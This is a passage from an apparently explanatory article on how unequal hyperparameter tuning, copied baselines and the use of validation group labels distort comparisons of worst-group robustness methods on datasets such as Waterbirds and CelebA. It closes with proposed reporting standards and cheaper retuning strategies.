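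The validation sets also contained very few bias-conflicting images where the shortcut was strongest. The Waterbirds validation set with 0.5% bias-conflicting images had only six of them, so one image changed $c$ by 17 points. Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate first and then the other settings, which can miss good combinations. They describe the search without giving ranges.

### Four recent papers

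Four method papers from 2025 and 2026, a small hand-picked sample, illustrate current practice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* introduces SCER, which adds two penalties to Group DRO. *NeuronTune* switches off hidden units that are more active on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, then retrains the last layer. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) learns some settings of Group DRO from validation data during training. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on fixed image features to give similar representations to images of the same class with different shortcut values.

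| Source | Search ranges and budget | Selection rule | Group labels in validation | Runs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | Ranges for every method; random search, number of draws not given | Worst-group accuracy | Yes, for all methods | 3 | Mostly copied on Waterbirds and CelebA, run anew on Colored MNIST |
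| *NeuronTune* | One chosen value per setting and dataset | Its own score, based on unit activations | No, but most rivals use them | 5 | Published figures in the main comparison |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 to 16 combinations for most rivals, defaults for others; own settings tuned on one dataset | Performance on validation data | Yes, for all or a small part of the data | 3 | Rerun on modified datasets |
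| Nadir and colleagues | Chosen values for each dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Inferred from a few expert labels | 5 | Rerun with a different network |

All four papers report repeated runs and at least some settings. None gives every method the same documented budget.

The three papers that use Waterbirds list very different scores for the same older methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

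| Source | Just Train Twice | Deep feature reweighting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | 72.0% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| *NeuronTune* | 86.7% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Nadir and colleagues | 84.5% | 82.2% | 87.1% |

Deep feature reweighting is 19 points ahead of Just Train Twice in the first row and 2 points behind it in the last. Nadir and colleagues' new method beats deep feature reweighting by 5 points in their own comparison, but it scores below what deep feature reweighting achieves in the other two rows. Part of the difference arises because Nadir and colleagues gave deep feature reweighting inferred shortcut labels instead of true ones.

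#### A copied baseline

SCER's lead over Group DRO depends on which published Group DRO score the comparison uses. In the main table of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, SCER reaches 91.2% on Waterbirds and Group DRO 78.6%, a lead of 12.6 points. An appendix follows the setup of Izmailov's team and uses that team's early-stopped Group DRO result, 90.7%. SCER reaches 91.7% in that comparison, a lead of 1.0 point. On CelebA, the lead falls from 2.4 points to 1.3.

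The search ranges may explain the low score in the main table. For image networks, they cover the learning rate and batch size but not weight decay, which made a large difference to Group DRO in experiments by Sagawa's team. The paper helpfully includes both comparisons, but if the one in the appendix is fairer, someone who read only the main table would overestimate the contribution of the new penalties about twelvefold.

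#### Unequal information

Unequal tuning can also hurt the new method. *NeuronTune* selects its own models without group labels but compares them with other methods' models selected by worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it leads Just Train Twice by 2.0 points (83.1% against 81.1%). In an appendix, the paper selects models for both methods by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels. Just Train Twice then falls to 52.3%, and the lead grows to 30.7 points.

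A method's other uses of the validation data also matter. NeuronTune uses validation images to find the units it switches off. When it used training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. The paper suggests that the network may have memorized the training images. On Waterbirds, the validation set's balanced backgrounds probably help too, but CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set.

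Shen and colleagues go further and use group-labeled validation images to train the network's features as well as to tune the settings. On a version of CelebA in which the rare group wears glasses only at test time, their simplest variant reaches 77.0%, compared with 59.2% for ordinary Group DRO. Some of this gain may come from the additional labeled training data rather than from better-tuned settings.

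#### A different network

Nadir and colleagues build their method on features from CLIP and its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP, but run Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One of their tasks is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, with medical devices as the shortcut. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.0%, about 14 points more than deep feature reweighting and 16 more than Just Train Twice. They also fitted a logistic regression to the same BiomedCLIP features, with loss weights inversely proportional to group size, and it reached 71.0%. Most of the lead over the older methods therefore probably comes from the features. On Waterbirds, the same baseline reached 79.4%, and the new method beat it by nearly 8 points.

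### Existing reporting standards

General machine-learning standards already cover much of this. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting the range of every hyperparameter, the number of search trials, the method for choosing values, the selection criterion and the settings of the best model. They also asked researchers to report expected validation performance as a function of the budget.

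*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the data split, and estimating how often one method beats the other rather than comparing only their means. Eve and colleagues' 2026 results on repeated splits support the first recommendation.

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist with every paper. Authors must state whether the paper reports the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they were chosen, error bars and the sources of variation they cover, and how much computing the experiments needed. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist does not require equal tuning, so a paper can satisfy it and still compare a thoroughly tuned method with a baseline copied from earlier work. Debiasing papers also need to report details that a general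 checklist does not cover, such as who had access to group labels.

### Performance as a function of budget

A single score per method hides how much searching it took to find it. Suppose that half of method A's configurations reach a worst-group accuracy of 80% and the other half 70%. Method B is harder to tune: one configuration in ten reaches 88%, and the rest reach 60%. If a researcher draws $n$ configurations at random and can identify the best one reliably, the expected results are

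$$\text{A: } 80 - 10 \times 0.5^n, \qquad \text{B: } 88 - 28 \times 0.9^n$$

The subtracted term in each formula is the cost of failing to draw any good configuration, multiplied by the probability of that failure.

| Configurations tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 78.2% |
| 12 | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 87.9% |

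Researchers would correctly find that A is better with a budget of 10 trials per method and that B is better with a budget of 20. The comparison is misleading only if they don't report the budget, or if they tune B with 50 trials and compare it with a result someone else got for A with 10.

Researchers can draw such a curve from a search they have already run, without training any more networks. Sort the $N$ configurations from the lowest validation score to the highest, and let $t_i$ be the test score of the $i$-th. If the search had included only $n$ of them, the expected test score of the selected one would be

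$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; t_i$$

The fraction is the probability that configuration $i$ has the highest validation score among the $n$ drawn. Using test scores for $t_i$ prevents the inflated best validation score from biasing the curve, but researchers must still select configurations by validation score alone.

Idrissi's team tried 50 configurations of ERM on Waterbirds, and their search shows why the curve is useful. If they had drawn only 10 of the 50 at random, they would have had a 20% chance of including the best one and a 31% chance of missing all of the five best.

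The curve depends on the search range and on whether the budget counts runs or computing time. A range full of values that work badly makes a method look hard to tune. When computing time per run differs widely between methods, a curve for each measure of budget is useful.

### What a comparison should state

A paper that compares debiasing methods should state the following for every method, including the baselines:

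| What to state | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The search range of each setting, the chosen value, and whether that value lies at the edge of the range | Treating a method as weak when its best settings lie outside the range |
| The number of configurations and the total computing time, including exploratory runs | Mistaking a larger search for a better method |
| How the authors set the ranges, and whether they had seen test results by then | Leakage from the test data through the choice of ranges |
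| The rule for choosing both settings and stopping point | Selecting one method's models for resistance to the shortcut and another's for average accuracy |
| Every use of group labels and validation images, including any training on them | Crediting a method with a gain that comes from extra supervision |
| The number of validation images in the smallest group | Trusting a choice that depended on a few lucky images |
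| Whether each baseline score is copied, rerun or retuned, with its source | Comparing a tuned method with an old or untuned baseline |
| The network, its pretraining, and any data augmentation | Mistaking better features for better debiasing |
| The optimizer, momentum, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps | Comparing a finished run with an undertrained one |
| What changed between repeats: seeds, configurations or data splits | Reading a spread over seeds as the full uncertainty |
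| How the authors define the groups, and the accuracy on each one | Overlooking a network that ignores one class or still follows the shortcut |

Papers should run tuned ERM as a simple baseline on the same network as the new method, and also tuned group balancing if the new method trains on group labels. Releasing the validation and test scores of every configuration would let readers plot the budget curves themselves.

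### Cheaper alternatives to full retuning

Few groups have the compute to do all this. The comparison by Idrissi's team took 7,000 training runs. Requiring as much from every paper would exclude small groups and could push them toward small datasets where the results mean less.

But most items in the list only take space to report, since authors already know their search ranges and selection rules. Where retuning every method takes too much compute, a narrower comparison is better than a long table of copied scores. Searching 20 configurations each for the new method, ERM and group balancing on two datasets takes 120 runs. Retraining the best configuration for each method and dataset five times adds 30, bringing the total to 150, or about 2% of the 7,000. Authors can still list published scores for other methods in a separate table that isn't used to rank them.

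Other savings are possible:

- Researchers can rerun a baseline with the best settings that anyone has published for the same network and dataset. This takes a handful of runs and would expose many weak baselines, although the borrowed settings may depend on details of the original code.
- If the new method changes only the last layer, they can compute the image features once and tune every method on them. Each run is then far cheaper. The results do not apply to methods that change the features.
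- They can tune once and then vary the seeds, the order of the data and the split when they retrain the winner. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this approximates a fully repeated search at about one fiftieth of the computing cost. It still misses some of the luck in the search itself.

A more experimental option is to learn the settings during training, as Shen and colleagues do. In their tests on the modified CelebA data, learned settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% and a grid search over 20 combinations gave 82.1%, a difference well within the spread between runs. Learning the settings was much faster on CelebA, where one run took 129 seconds, compared with about 50,000 seconds for a 16-combination search of the closest existing method (3,145 seconds per run). On Colored MNIST, one run with learned settings took 6,674 seconds, slightly longer than the whole 16-combination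 search.

This approach also needs validation data. In its error bound, the penalty for tuning grows with the number of learned settings and shrinks only with the square root of the size of the smallest validation group. A small research team that learns its own method's settings this way would also have to use the same labeled images to tune the baselines, or state clearly that it did not.
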